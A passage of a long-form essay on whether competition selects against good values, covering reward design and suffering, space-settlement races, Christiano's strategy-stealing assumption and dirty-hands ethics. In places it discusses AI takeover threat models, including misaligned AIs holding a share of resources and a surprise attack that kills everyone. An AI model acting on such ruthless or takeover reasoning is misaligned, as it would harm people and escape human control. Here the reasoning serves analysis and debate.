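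Evidence from animal learning gives only weak support to the idea that designers would need pain. Tomasik's *Why Organisms Feel Both Suffering and Happiness* collects early experiments in which rats choosing between two options learned faster from punishment alone than from reward alone. Studies from the 1950s and 1960s found something similar in people. But the advantage may come from information. With two options, a learner who is punished can infer that the other option is right, while a learner who is rewarded may have just guessed correctly. A study with four options found no difference between punishment and reward. If information explains the advantage, a designer could give fuller corrections without causing pain.

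Pain also makes animals avoid injury and look after the injuries they have, and it is harder to get both behaviors with pleasure. The computer scientist Len Schubert, whom Tomasik quotes, imagined a robot that enjoys nursing a damaged leg. Such a robot would damage its leg in order to nurse it. A robot that enjoyed narrow escapes would look for danger, and one that enjoyed being safe might neglect an accidental injury.

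Adding a constant to every feeling, so that an injury was merely less pleasant than good health, might not remove the suffering. In a simple learning program with a fixed lifespan of *T* steps, adding *c* to the reward at every step raises the total by *cT* whatever the program does, so its best plan stays the same. Tomasik infers that its experience would probably stay the same too, since a robot that still yelled for help would presumably still be suffering. The constant can change the best plan if the program can finish early. A bonus for every step encourages it to take longer and a penalty encourages it to finish sooner, which is why programmers often use small penalties. Competition on speed may therefore favour negative rewards, although a negative reward is not necessarily painful.

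Whether a program's owner uses reward or punishment could also depend on which takes fewer resources. Suppose a program produces 100 units on nine days out of ten and 50 on the tenth, and every unit of feeling, good or bad, takes the same resources to create. The owner can mark the difference with 50 units of pleasure on each good day, 450 in total, or with 50 units of pain on the bad day. If the program instead produced 150 on the tenth day, pleasure would take one-ninth the resources of pain. The scheme that uses the fewest resources always attaches no feeling to the median result, so the miserable jobs would be routine ones in which the only unusual results are failures.

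This calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. If doubling a feeling's intensity quadrupled the resources it used, the most efficient zero point would be the average result, and pleasure and pain would cancel exactly. In ordinary software, the difference in resource use mostly disappears because, as Tomasik notes, a program can store every reward in the same number of bits.

In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), Carl Shulman compared hardware built only to produce as much pleasure as possible with hardware built only to produce pain. He expected them to produce equal amounts per unit of energy, since both would need the same links to memory and decision-making. He thought pain seems stronger to us because an animal loses more offspring from a deadly injury than it gains from one mating. Simon Knutsson objected that it is unclear what it means to add up or compare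 units of pleasure and pain. Shulman's argument deliberately leaves out minds that have work to do, so it doesn't show that pleasure would motivate a worker with as little energy as pain. A commenter added that open competition would select against both kinds of hardware, because neither helps its owner to reproduce.

*An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* makes a more hopeful argument about efficiency. It holds that people are generally lazy, not evil, so they cause suffering only when it saves them effort. It adds that the most efficient solutions don't seem to involve suffering, so better technology should reduce it. Tractors fit this argument well, because they replaced millions of working horses and mules. But sixty years of better technology made chickens' lives worse, because farmers still needed the birds and used tools like battery cages to get more out of them. Meat grown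 without animals might eventually replace farmed chickens, but a great deal of suffering can occur before people reach the most efficient solution.

Designers could also consider an AI's experiences directly. *Qualia Optimization* (Thomas, 2025) sets out mathematical problems in which the quality of an AI's possible experiences counts alongside its performance. When two designs perform equally well, a firm can choose the happier one without losing any performance. But if the happier one performs slightly worse, a competitive firm will be under pressure to choose the other, assuming it can tell which is which.

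### Would the winners mind?

In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, Jim Buhler argues that a race to settle space favours values that help their holders expand, so we should expect the largest civilisations to have such values. He thinks concern for suffering is especially likely to disappear. A group that wants happiness but also minds suffering will sometimes hold back to avoid causing it, so it will expand more slowly than a group that wants happiness and is indifferent to suffering.

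Suppose every possible project creates 10 units of happiness and between 0 and 20 units of suffering, spread evenly. Nobody in either of two groups is cruel, but one group weighs happiness and suffering equally and accepts half of the projects, while the other is indifferent to suffering and accepts them all. If the indifferent group therefore grows by 10% per generation and the other by 5%, the indifferent group will be about ten times as large after 50 generations.

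The numbers are invented, and Buhler is very unsure how strong the effect would be. It would be weak if harmless methods were nearly as good, or if people who mind suffering could expand first and prevent it later. But the effect doesn't require good values to disappear altogether. The winners might love art and happiness and still ignore the pain of the minds that work for them, much as many kind people eat factory-farmed chicken.

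### Competition as a source of kindness

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, defended competition in a December 2025 talk at a workshop in San Diego. He pointed out that some organisms already live under the conditions Alexander fears. Plankton compete for sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet competition has produced an enormous variety of them, and no single super-plankton has replaced the rest. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising in attacking it, so its advantage shrinks.

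Competition also produced humans. Millidge argues that our ancestors evolved affection, play and anger while competing hard to survive, and that traits mostly drift at random when resources are plentiful. A group whose members help each other can beat individuals who fight among themselves, so selection favoured feelings that hold groups together. Affection maintains alliances, and anger punishes cheats. Envy is also useful because it makes people resist anyone who is becoming too powerful. Societies later turned these feelings into teachable rules, such as the rule against stealing.

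This is good evidence that fierce competition can produce kindness. But Millidge expects that only under certain conditions, and several of them don't hold when one side is much stronger than the other.

The most important condition is that the parties have roughly equal power. Millidge notes that being stronger than any one person is very different from being stronger than everyone combined, since the weak can join forces. Ten people with a strength of 1 each can stop one with a strength of 5. But if the strong one wins over three of them, his side has 8 against 7, and the other seven lose their protection. Alliances protect those whose help somebody needs, so they have never protected hens, which have no help to offer.

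Both sides must also be able to gain from dealing with each other. The strong and the weak often can, but that doesn't protect the weak if the strong would gain more by force. Domar's landowner could have hired the peasant family, but he gained more by tying them to the land.

Millidge's next condition is memory and reputation, which make repeated dealings work. Repeated dealings help the weaker side only if it has something it can withhold. Slaves and owners often dealt with each other every day for decades, but slaves who worked slowly risked a whipping. Reputation depends on who is watching. An owner who cheated other planters would lose business, while one who broke a promise to a slave could usually carry on as before. In Britain, cruelty to slaves became a political liability when voters, who were not slaves themselves, decided to punish it.

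People must also be able to catch and punish cheating. When one party is stronger, usually it punishes the weaker one for disobedience, but nobody makes it keep its own promises.

Communication lets people negotiate and form alliances. Animals mostly can't negotiate with us, and humans might have similar trouble with AIs. Millidge expects AIs to share their internal states directly, almost telepathically, while people still have to talk. He suggests connecting human brains to computers so that we can take part. Without that, faster communication would help AIs cooperate with each other and could leave humans further behind.

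His last condition is limited computing power. People follow simple rules against stealing and killing partly because they can't work out every case in which they would gain by breaking them. A mind that could do so might cooperate only when it benefited. The weak would suffer most, since they benefit when the strong follow a rule without checking whether they could get away with breaking it. One commenter on the talk argued that even ordinary people quickly drop habits that stop being useful. On this view, only friendship that people value for itself would last, and competition might favour minds that merely act friendly when it benefits them.

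So nearly all of these conditions can hold among equals, but most fail between a powerful group and those it can safely ignore. Another commenter objected that human kindness developed among people of similar power, and that our treatment of other species is "not encouraging". Millidge appears to have replied, agreeing that competition doesn't always produce goodness and adding that cooperation may be common in the future without including humans.

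Millidge still thinks AIs could be better at cooperating than people are. They might read each other's thoughts, remember a betrayal for centuries, or merge into larger minds. A merged mind would need values that attracted new members, and he compares this to how liberal societies grew by letting people with different beliefs work together. But a growing alliance only needs to appeal to the members it wants.

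### Hanson's case for more "evil"

Hanson agrees that competition shaped morality, but his 2026 account of how is much darker. He puts "good" and "evil" in quotation marks, to mean roughly what people praise and condemn. Early human groups had norms against violence, bragging and forming factions, but he thinks people became cleverer mainly by learning to profess those norms while secretly plotting with allies. He sees the same pattern in predators, which evolved larger and more inventive brains than their prey, in war, which drove the development of farming societies, and in capitalism, which has driven change since industrialisation. In his account, moral norms then adapted to these stronger forces, as when religions came to support wars.

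Hanson still wants more competition, because he thinks values drift without it. He argues that rich and peaceful societies now face little pressure to keep habits that help them survive, so their values change quickly, often in ways that make survival less likely. Eventually insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, might replace them, and things like open inquiry could disappear. He thinks the only way to preserve something unusual for long is to make it part of a culture that competes well. He considers capitalism the strongest force for adaptation we have, so he would let it run most things, perhaps including governments and the raising of children. He opposes a world government that would protect today's values from competition, because those values are drifting too.

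Hanson's argument doesn't show that a successful culture would preserve what matters, though he is right that a culture that dies out preserves nothing. Strong selection quickly changes a culture in whatever direction helps it win. Open inquiry may survive because it makes money, but care for people who can't work has no such protection. Some of what Hanson calls drift may be moral progress. Britain turned against the slave trade when it was rich and no rival could match its navy, and tougher competition might have prevented that change.

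Capitalism has also probably not been such a strong form of selection. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* argues that firms vary and go bankrupt but can't reproduce. The best-run firms don't produce copies of themselves that take over every industry, and a new division may be nothing like its parent. Selection changes a population only to the extent that winners pass on their traits. If the firms that survive a recession average 10 points above the rest on some scale of ruthlessness, and new firms inherit a tenth of that difference, the new generation is only 1 point more ruthless than the old. If the survivors could copy themselves exactly, it would be 10 points more ruthless.

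Gwern makes a similar point about cultures, which rarely die out but change quickly for other reasons. That supports Hanson's worry about drift. But it also makes past markets a poor guide to competition between AI firms, because software can be copied exactly. Decent firms may have survived until now partly because ruthless ones could not be copied this way.

### What a fully competitive world might keep

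In Carlsmith's example, a middle-sized fish owes its existence to a process that will next produce a bigger fish to eat it. The small fish before it had already made a mistake, by its own standards, when it helped produce something that ate it. Carlsmith's point applies to Millidge as well as Hanson. We can be glad that competition gave us friendship when friendship helped our ancestors win, without expecting competition to keep favoring it.

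Carlsmith objects to trusting the competitive process wherever it leads, but he doesn't want to freeze the world as it is. In the ForeCast interview he says human morality is incoherent and badly applied, and he expects a good future to look very different from the present. He also values some competition, because institutions that face none tend to stagnate.

Carlsmith expects the winners of unlimited competition to have at least extremely intelligent minds and complicated technology, even if they care only about expanding. Real locusts compete poorly in the long run because they strip the crops with no plan for getting more, and a cancer that kills its host dies too. A civilisation that spread between stars would need excellent spaceships, factories to build them and a deep understanding of physics. He finds only limited comfort in this, because the minds might not be conscious and the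 machines might be complicated without being valuable.

Tomasik thinks consciousness would probably survive competition, since it seems useful for planning and for understanding oneself. If he is right, Bostrom's prosperous world without conscious beings is less likely, but a world full of suffering workers is more likely. People who mainly fear suffering therefore have some reason to hope that consciousness isn't useful, even though that would make the empty world more likely.

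Very intelligent winners might also discover what is good. The physicist David Deutsch has argued that societies can keep learning only if they tolerate criticism and correct their mistakes, and that they can make moral progress in the same way. That would favour open societies in any long contest that depended on knowledge. But a society can know that something is wrong and do it anyway. Tomasik points to brilliant people who know how farm animals suffer and still eat meat.

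Carlsmith makes the same objection using mathematics. Getting mathematics right usually helps people gain power, so competition favours minds that are good at it. But if being wrong about one branch brought more power, strong enough selection would produce minds that were brilliant at everything else but wrong about that branch. Morality could be like that branch, even if there are moral truths and every intelligent mind feels some pull towards them. Wherever that pull made minds less competitive, selection would weaken it. If the contest ended early enough, the winners might still feel the pull and have time to act on it.

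## Can good agents copy the winning strategy?

An agent that expects competition to erode its values could compete as hard as its rivals, protect its values in the meantime, and start doing good only after it had won. If this works, good values aren't a disadvantage even in a very long contest, because good and bad competitors behave alike until the end. Much of the early debate about this plan concerned space settlement, where a race could last billions of years with nobody to regulate it.

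### Settlers who cannot slow down

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) tried to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. He imagined colonists who send out "seeds", ships that land at a star, build up a colony and launch more seeds. The colonists differ in what they want. Nobody can enforce property rights over empty stars, so the first to land keeps the star. Eventually, the colonists at the front will be those whose ancestors moved as fast as anyone could sustain, whatever most colonists would have preferred.

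At the very front, an average of only one of each colony's seeds survives to settle another star. Suppose colonies wait 100 years and launch 1,000 seeds each, and two of them survive on average. A colony that launched after 95 years might produce only 600 seeds, but 1.2 of them would survive on average, and its descendants would pull ahead. Others would then launch earlier too, until none could go faster without dying out. In Hanson's notation, the front moves at the highest value of *x*/*T* for which *R*/(*C* × *A*) is at least 1. Here *x* is the distance a seed flies, *T* is the time from one landing to the next, *R* is the amount of resources a colony has available, *C* is the amount needed for each seed, and *A* is the number of seeds it takes for one to survive.

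Colonists who fell behind but kept their ancestors' values would hurry after the front instead of building anything lasting. Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Selection in the model acts only on speed, so nothing in it makes the colonists cruel. The model leaves out agreements between colonies. *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period.

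Selection also needs many generations. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists go through many because they travel in short hops. If each hop covered 1,000 light-years, the wave would need ten million generations to cross 10 billion light-years. *Relativistic Colonization* describes an alternative from Armstrong and Sandberg, who argued that a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe would then send copies to the stars around it. This would take about two generations, too few for selection between colonies to have much effect.

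### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Carl Shulman replied to Hanson in 2012 by imagining a race between two neighbouring civilisations that set out at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into homes for people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts value only expansion, and the lives they create are worth much less or are bad.

Shulman thought the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as fast as the Locusts. They could settle galaxies at nearly full speed and start creating good lives only after reaching the most distant ones. Until then, their probes would differ from Locust probes only in carrying an instruction about what to do at the end. A probe that can copy itself at a distant star already needs an AI, star maps and a library of technology, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The instruction might add a billionth to that, or less if it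 were just a command to obey later orders. Most of a probe's mass isn't data, so Shulman guessed that the extra load might slow it by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had gone 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, which is less than four days' travel. Chance differences, such as the distances between stars or a collision with a meteorite, would matter far more.

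In an endless universe, even a speed penalty of a trillionth would be too much, because the faster side would eventually surround the slower one. But space is expanding, and galaxies beyond some billions of light-years are receding too quickly for any probe to reach. We can estimate how much this helps by placing the two home stars 10 light-years apart and ignoring the expansion. The slower side then reaches everything first inside a sphere that stretches away from its rival, with a radius of about 10 light-years divided by twice the speed penalty.

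| Speed penalty | Radius of the sphere that the slower side reaches first |
|---|---|
| 1% | 500 light-years |
| One part in a million | 5 million light-years |
| One part in a billion | 5 billion light-years |
| One part in a trillion | 5 trillion light-years |

If the penalty is a trillionth, the two sides split the reachable universe almost evenly, because the sphere is so much larger than it. If the penalty is 1%, the Eudaimonians get almost nothing. Shulman's conclusion therefore depends on good values slowing the agents who hold them no more than a stored instruction would.

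A late start is a bigger disadvantage than a slightly slower ship. If both sides travel at close to the speed of light, a side that launches one year late still reaches about 45% of the distant stars first. A side that spends ten years thinking first reaches none, because its rival's probes arrive before it has launched. One comment on Carlsmith's talk warns that a race to launch probes could disadvantage people who want to reflect first.

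Shulman also considered deliberate waste, such as dismantling clusters of galaxies to build telescopes that would help the front move a trillionth faster for a while. The Eudaimonians would copy this early on, as long as the extra speed gained them more than it used up. They would stop as empty space ran out, and they would have no reason to burn the last galaxies they reached. Hanson agreed that this could work for a side that began with a large part of the frontier, but thought it would require a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

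Another commenter asked whether the probes might suffer. Running out of energy between stars could feel like starving, and on Hanson's account nearly every probe at the front fails. Shulman replied that probes would be mostly engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for a mind, and that far more resources would later go into good lives. His reply is plausible, but it depends on the numbers. Suppose a trillion probes fail for each one that succeeds, and each success founds a world where a billion people live well for a million years. If every failed probe suffers for a year, there are a thousand years of good life for each year of suffering. If each suffers for a thousand years, which is not long for a ship adrift between stars, the years of suffering equal the years of good life.

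### Does selection favour patience?

In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a similar argument about competition in general. He denied that natural selection favours selfishness as such, because anyone who cares about the distant future, for whatever reason, has to survive and gather resources. Someone who hopes to fill the universe with happy people has to expand first too, because otherwise a rival who wants to fill it with copies of himself would expand unchecked.

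He thought selection favours patience instead. Suppose everyone earns 5% a year on their wealth. Patient people spend a fifth of that and reinvest the rest, so their wealth grows by 4% a year, while impatient people spend four fifths and grow theirs by 1%. If the patient start with 1% of all wealth, they will own about 78% of it after 200 years.

Animals are not like this, and Christiano offered two explanations. They can't plan backwards from a distant goal, so evolution had to give them immediate drives to eat, fight and breed. They also can't pass on their aims reliably, because each offspring starts with a fresh set. Charities have a similar problem, because they can grow only by hiring people, who gradually pull them back towards the values of the general population. Machines that could plan far ahead and copy their goals exactly would have neither problem.

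Christiano also expected patient people to be fairly decent. People's hopes for the distant future tend to be more generous than their everyday wants. He guessed that humanity's long-term wishes were perhaps 10 times worse than his own, but probably not 1,000 times worse. He thought altruists would create most of the future's value even if they held only 1% of the resources, because selfish people have little reason to create large, happy populations.

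But fanatics can be patient too. *Should we expect the future to be good?* (Crawford, 2024) adds them to a model in which groups spread at different rates. Well-meaning people who care about the long term start at 1% of the population and spread 50% faster than people who care only about the short term. Fanatics start at 0.2% and spread 20% faster than the well-meaning group. The well-meaning group grows to just over 20% of the population, then shrinks as the fanatics take over.

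Crawford doesn't expect any fanatical movement to keep such a lead indefinitely. He thinks well-meaning people may reason better and compromise more easily, but fanatics are more willing to seize power ruthlessly and silence dissent, and he sees no principled way to put odds on the result. Patience may help altruists stay competitive, but it gives them no advantage over anyone equally patient. Even widespread agreement about what is good might not be enough, because, according to Forethought, the people who agree must also be motivated to bring it about.

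### The strategy-stealing assumption

In 2019 Christiano called a version of this idea the strategy-stealing assumption. He borrowed the name from a mathematical argument that the second player in games such as noughts and crosses can't have a guaranteed way to win. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method, since an extra mark on the board never hurts. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible.

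Christiano considered a world where humans control 99% of the resources and AIs with other goals control 1%. He assumed that for any strategy the AIs could use to shape the long-run future, a human group of similar size has a matching strategy that captures as much "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later how to use it, as they can with money but not with a factory that can make only paperclips. Humans need flexibility because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

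The humans could then divide into 99 groups, each as large as the AIs' group and using an equally good strategy. By symmetry, each of the 100 groups should expect 1% of the future, so humans should expect to keep 99% of it. Christiano took this step from the researcher Jessica Taylor.

The symmetry protects an existing majority, but good agents who start with 1% of the resources can expect to end up with only 1%. The assumption holds only that an equally good strategy is available from the start, so critics misread it when they objected that a copier is always one move behind. A surprise attack is a more serious difficulty. One commenter pointed out that an AI with 1% of the resources might kill everyone else before they knew they had an enemy.

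The Chatham Islands show another limit. If Moriori did outnumber the invaders two to one, by the same symmetry they would have held about two-thirds of the islands. But an equally effective strategy would have required killing, which their law forbade.

Christiano thought the assumption was only close enough to true to be a useful default, and he listed eleven ways it could fail. He worried most that people might not manage to build AIs that share their goals. Several of the other failures would give ruthless agents an advantage.

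A group with 1% of the resources could threaten to destroy the world unless it received half of everything. The majority can't copy that strategy because it already has nearly everything it could demand. Christiano had no firm view on how serious this problem was.

Some agents may not care whether the world survives, which lets them take risks that others refuse. For example, a technology might give its user 5% more resources but have a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. A careful agent declines because the gamble lowers its expected resources (0.9 × 1.05 < 1). An agent that cares only about its position if the world survives will accept. After 20 gambles, the world has a 12% chance of still existing. If it does, the reckless agent has about 2.7 times the resources it started with, and people may well admire its judgment. Christiano thought such accidents were a smaller danger than deliberate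 attempts to cause extinction, though he acknowledged that technology could change this.

People also want things besides influence over the distant future. If AIs hold 1% of resources and devote all of it to gaining that influence, while humans devote a tenth of their 99%, the AIs end up with about 9% of the influence. Christiano noted that agents who care only about the future might also expand more ruthlessly. He expected this loss of influence to happen only once, and he thought a majority could recover some of it, for instance by taxing savers. Instead of copying a minority's harmful method, a majority may also be able to stop the minority from using it.

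### When the strategy does the harm

Carlsmith illustrates the assumption with a utilitarian competing against an AI that wants only paperclips. They can gather resources in exactly the same way and differ only in what they finally build. But suppose the best way to gather resources involves suffering, exploitation or tyranny. The utilitarian sees that harm as bad in itself, so copying the strategy makes the outcome worse by its own standards, while the AI loses nothing because it cares only about paperclips.

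Christiano's assumption could still hold in this case, because it concerns influence. The utilitarian can copy the strategy and become as powerful as its rival, but it can't be as satisfied with the result. South was in this position when it matched North by using captives and hated doing so.

Shulman's Eudaimonians avoid the problem because fast travel is mostly harmless, apart from any suffering in the probes. They can postpone doing good because an unused star will still be there later. Help for victims can't be postponed in the same way. An egg farmer who dislikes cages could keep using them until he had outlasted his competitors and then spend his fortune on better barns, but by then the hens he had caged would be dead.

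Carlsmith also lists side constraints, which are rules against certain kinds of act even when they would bring better results overall. A hero who refuses to lie or cheat is at a disadvantage against a villain who will, though Carlsmith observes that in fiction the hero usually wins. An agent that only weighs harm against gains will copy a ruthless strategy if the prize is large enough, as a galaxy nearly always will be, while an agent with a side constraint will still refuse. Carlsmith isn't surprised that the strategy-stealing assumption came from a tradition that judges acts by their results, since it seems most natural to people who expect all competitors to act alike until the end.

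Some agents would object to the suffering if they thought about it, but they never think about it. Carlsmith counts this as an advantage too. A company that doesn't ask whether its workers or animals suffer saves what it would spend on finding out and on gentler methods. It can gain on a rival that checks, even if it is making a mistake by its own standards.

Agents that value only expansion ("locusts") can do things that nobody else would want to copy. In Carlsmith's example, they burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maker wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips, so it would gladly agree with the utilitarian not to race this way, but locusts have no other use for the galaxy. If burning it really made them 1% faster, their rivals would have to burn galaxies too or lose nearly everything. If the gain were only a trillionth, as in Shulman's example, their rivals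 could mostly ignore it. Carlsmith says he isn't an expert on the physics, and nobody knows which figure is closer.

In the discussion after the talk, Carlsmith conceded that choosing a rival to suit his argument was "a little cheat-sy". It would be very surprising if no possible set of values had any advantage over good ones. But a real competitor might have its own side constraints or also need to protect fragile humans. Locusts suit his argument especially well because he gave them a desire for the waste that everyone else would agree to avoid, and the process that produces real competitors may never produce locusts.

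That concession weakens the argument about locusts more than the argument about harmful strategies. Wanting only to expand is a strange desire, but a rival can profit from cruelty just by not minding it, and such indifference is common. Southern planters wanted wealth and a secure old age, and factory farmers want to stay in business. Carlsmith also suggests that expansion-only values could arise gradually. Agents that come to love power or growth for its own sake may get a little more of it than those that want it only as a means, so selection could favour agents with some of the locust's desire long before any agent wants nothing else.

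### If defence is easy in space

One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought he was too worried about locusts. The commenter estimated about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space, meaning that whoever reaches resources first can hold them with little effort. Stars are so far apart that an attacker would have to send enormous forces to overcome defences that took up only a small part of the owner's resources. The commenter also estimated that leaving locusts entirely alone would lose about 20% of the future's expected value.

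Strong defences would protect locusts' stars as well as those of good civilisations, but the estimate of a 20% loss seems to assume that locusts take everything if attack is easier and nothing if defence is. If locusts reached half of the galaxies first, good civilisations could expect to hold 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, of what they would have had without locusts. The 20% estimate makes sense only if locusts start late or with few resources.

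The same commenter mentioned some reasons for doubt. The most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge an attack, so defending them would take a lot of resources. Another concern was vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state that would spread and destroy whatever it reached. The commenter put the chance that someone could trigger this at about 40%, but treated it separately because it wins nobody any resources. Phil Torres argued in Nautilus that colonising space could make human annihilation more likely, while *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* calls that picture "largely flawed".

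If defence is easy, conquest and arms races are much less dangerous. Good civilisations could keep what they had without matching the locusts' weapons, and ruthlessness that helps only in war would bring little advantage. But easy defence wouldn't prevent a race to reach the stars first, or stop anyone from winning it by harmful means. An agent with side constraints would be safe within its borders, but it might end up with less territory. Others could also still threaten to hurt people inside their own territory. Another commenter pointed out that if a distant offshoot of humanity began causing suffering on a vast scale, nobody could fight a just war to end it.

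### Values that have to last

The plan to compete first and do good later also fails if the winner no longer wants to do good. According to an argument from 2022, there is at least a 30% chance that competition will go on shaping values indefinitely. On this argument, a clever agent can adopt a rival's strategy and use the gains later. But it also has to make sure that its successors, including later versions of itself, still want the same things. An agent that is happy for any successor to have power can skip this. If checking uses up 2% of a lineage's resources in each generation, then after 100 generations that lineage will have about 13% as much as one that doesn't check.

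The careless founder may not get what it wanted either, because its descendants may want something else. But there is also some selection pressure to preserve values, since agents that create successors like themselves leave more of their own kind. If the 2022 argument is right, selection will therefore favour moderate loyalty to old values, which would still let values change over long periods.

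One critic replied that checking would take almost no resources. Minds powerful enough to take stars apart could check each successor ten times, and they would have strong reason to, since a mistake could create a dangerous enemy. The response was that successors become harder to check as the checkers become more capable. A superintelligence could easily verify a mind as simple as a human's, but perhaps not another superintelligence. An AI that had somehow learned to want paperclips might not know what inside it produced that desire, or how to build it into a new design. Shulman had expected error-correcting codes to keep the Eudaimonians' instructions intact. These may be enough for probes that only make exact copies of themselves, but they won't help an agent that has to redesign its own mind to keep up with its rivals.

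Ruthless strategies probably make this problem worse. An agent that intends to exploit others for a thousand years and then stop needs officials or machines to do the exploiting. It will promote the ones that do it well, and they may have their own reasons to continue. Buchanan gives the examples of the Russian and Chinese revolutions, in which people who overthrew one system of domination built another, which suggests that this can happen within a few years.

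Continued competition would also wear away some bad values. An AI with one fixed goal, such as making paperclips, would have as much trouble keeping that goal for a billion years as anyone else. The 2022 argument includes a guess that a future under successors whose values change like this would be about 10% as good, on average, as one that humans controlled, and much better than a universe of paperclips. According to the same argument, competition can settle into many different stable patterns, so a society's starting values can still affect where it ends up. On this view, people should try to create successors whose flourishing would be good in itself, because no successor is likely to serve human wishes forever.

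## Should a good agent count the harm against a winning strategy?

An agent that could keep its values through a long contest would still have to decide whether to win by hurting others. Thinking a harm is bad is different from refusing to cause it, and people can have either attitude without the other. A general may grieve over every civilian death and still order the bombing, while a pacifist who would never kill may care little about killings by other people.

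### An illustrative model

The numbers in this model are invented. An agent with good values is competing for control of the future. By its standards, the future would be worth 1,000 if it controlled everything. It wins a share of 0.5 if it competes ruthlessly and 0.4 if it holds back. In this first version of the model, whatever its rivals control is worth nothing to it.

If ruthlessness does a single harm of 30, the agent gets 500 − 30 = 470 by copying its rivals' methods and 400 by holding back, so it copies them. If the harm is 150, copying would leave it with 350, so it holds back. A rival in its place that valued its own future just as highly but was indifferent to the harm would get 500 in both cases.

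The caring agent therefore falls short of 500 by 30 in the first case and by 100 in the second. Because it can choose the smaller loss, its shortfall is the lesser of the harm and the value of the share it would give up by holding back. It loses 100 whether the harm is 101 or 10,000, since it holds back in both cases.

The shortfall doesn't show that the caring agent would do better to stop caring. The indifferent agent's 500 leaves out the harm to its victims. If both agents would build the same future and the harm is 150, the indifferent agent's victory is worth only 350 by the caring agent's standards, which are the ones the caring agent has to use when it chooses.

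So far the harm has happened once. Suppose instead that it lasts as long as the winner's power, as it might if the winner ruled through forced labour, and removes 30% of the value of everything the winner controls. Ruthlessness then yields 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 of the future's full value, compared with 0.4 for restraint, so restraint is better. The two are equal when the loss is 20%. The size of the future doesn't affect this comparison, because the harm grows in proportion to it.

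### When a rival would do it anyway

A rival may be ready to take the captives if the caring agent doesn't, in which case the harm of 150 happens either way. Copying still leaves the agent with 350, but holding back now leaves it with 400 − 150 = 250. An agent that only disvalues the harm should therefore copy, while one that refuses to cause it will hold back and accept an outcome it considers worse by 100.

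| Illustration | Competing ruthlessly | Holding back |
|---|---|---|
| One-off harm of 30 | 470 | 400 |
| One-off harm of 150 | 350 | 400 |
| Harm of 150 that a rival would otherwise do to the same victims | 350 | 250 |
| Lasting harm that takes 30% of the value | 350 | 400 |

It matters whether the same victims would suffer anyway. When North and South each forced their own captives to fight, South could have spared its captives whatever North did. The egg farmer who gave up cages and then had to sell to a neighbour was much closer to the third row of the table, because his hens went back into cages. Many cases fall in between. A slave trader who left the business could expect competitors to buy some of the captives he would have bought, but fewer buyers would lower the price, and some raids would no longer be worth making. Only the harm that the agent adds should count against copying.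 If the total harm is 150, copying becomes the better choice once more than a third of it would happen regardless.

### Political necessity and dirty hands

Machiavelli thought that a ruler surrounded by people who are not good must learn "how not to be good". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* adds that he wanted the prince to keep up an appearance of virtue, and to behave virtuously when he had little to lose by it. In *Political Action* (1973), the American political theorist Michael Walzer argues that Machiavelli was not claiming that success makes cruelty good. Walzer points out that if good results did make cruelty good, a prince would only have to learn a new and more roundabout way of being good.

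Walzer reads Machiavelli as holding that cruelty is always bad, even when its effects show that a ruler used it well. Romulus murdered his brother, and people excuse him because Rome flourished. Walzer suspects that people often simply forget a ruler's crimes when they praise his success. If so, winners will look better than they were, and the tracking claim will seem to have more support than it has.

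In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), the German sociologist Max Weber contrasted an "ethic of ultimate ends", which means doing what is right and leaving the results to God, with an "ethic of responsibility", which means answering for the results you could foresee. Weber thought politicians needed the second ethic because politics depends on violence, but he warned that they could lose their souls by following it. The contrast is too sharp, since a person who would never torture anyone can still care deeply about consequences. Walzer objects that Weber's tragic leader decides for himself how much guilt he can bear, so only his own capacity for suffering limits his crimes. Weber also admired the mature politician who finally says "I can do no other", but he didn't say when a politician should reach that point.

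Walzer begins by arguing that even politicians who would like to behave better probably can't, because others will lie for power and "it is the others who set the terms of the competition". In his first example, a good candidate can win an important election only by promising school construction contracts to a dishonest local party boss. In the second, a new leader who has promised to end a colonial war must decide whether to order the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where bombs will explode within a day. He orders it even though he believes that torture is always wrong.

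Walzer thinks both men may be doing the right thing and are still guilty of a wrong, which he calls having dirty hands. He prefers a leader who feels the guilt, because such a leader will not break moral rules too quickly or too often. Nick and de Wijze (2023) note that for fifty years everyone writing on the problem has had to engage with Walzer's article.

Many critics find the position contradictory. The philosopher Kai Nielsen replied that a leader with only bad options should choose the lesser evil, and that feeling guilty afterwards is different from being guilty. Walzer had anticipated something like this, observing that people who break a moral rule for good reasons usually offer an excuse as well as a justification, and that an excuse admits a fault. That is a fair description of how people talk, but they could be wrong to talk that way.

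Nielsen and Walzer would often recommend the same act, so their disagreement matters mainly after the act. An agent that believes it has wronged people has a reason to make amends, which could also reduce the harm, while one that thinks it merely chose the lesser evil may consider the matter closed. The philosopher Stephen de Wijze argues that when a democracy's leaders dirty their hands, all its citizens, including those who opposed the decision, owe the victims restitution, perhaps through higher taxes.

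Walzer later became much stricter. In 1973 he wrote that it was "often right" to get one's hands dirty in politics, but by 2004 he allowed it only when the survival of the whole community was at stake. The party boss's deal would fail that test. Ruthlessness in the model would also fail, even when the harm is only 30, because an agent that can keep 0.4 of the future by holding back is not facing destruction. The stricter rule gives up 70 in that case, but it stops an agent from treating every chance of a larger share as an emergency.

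### Side constraints

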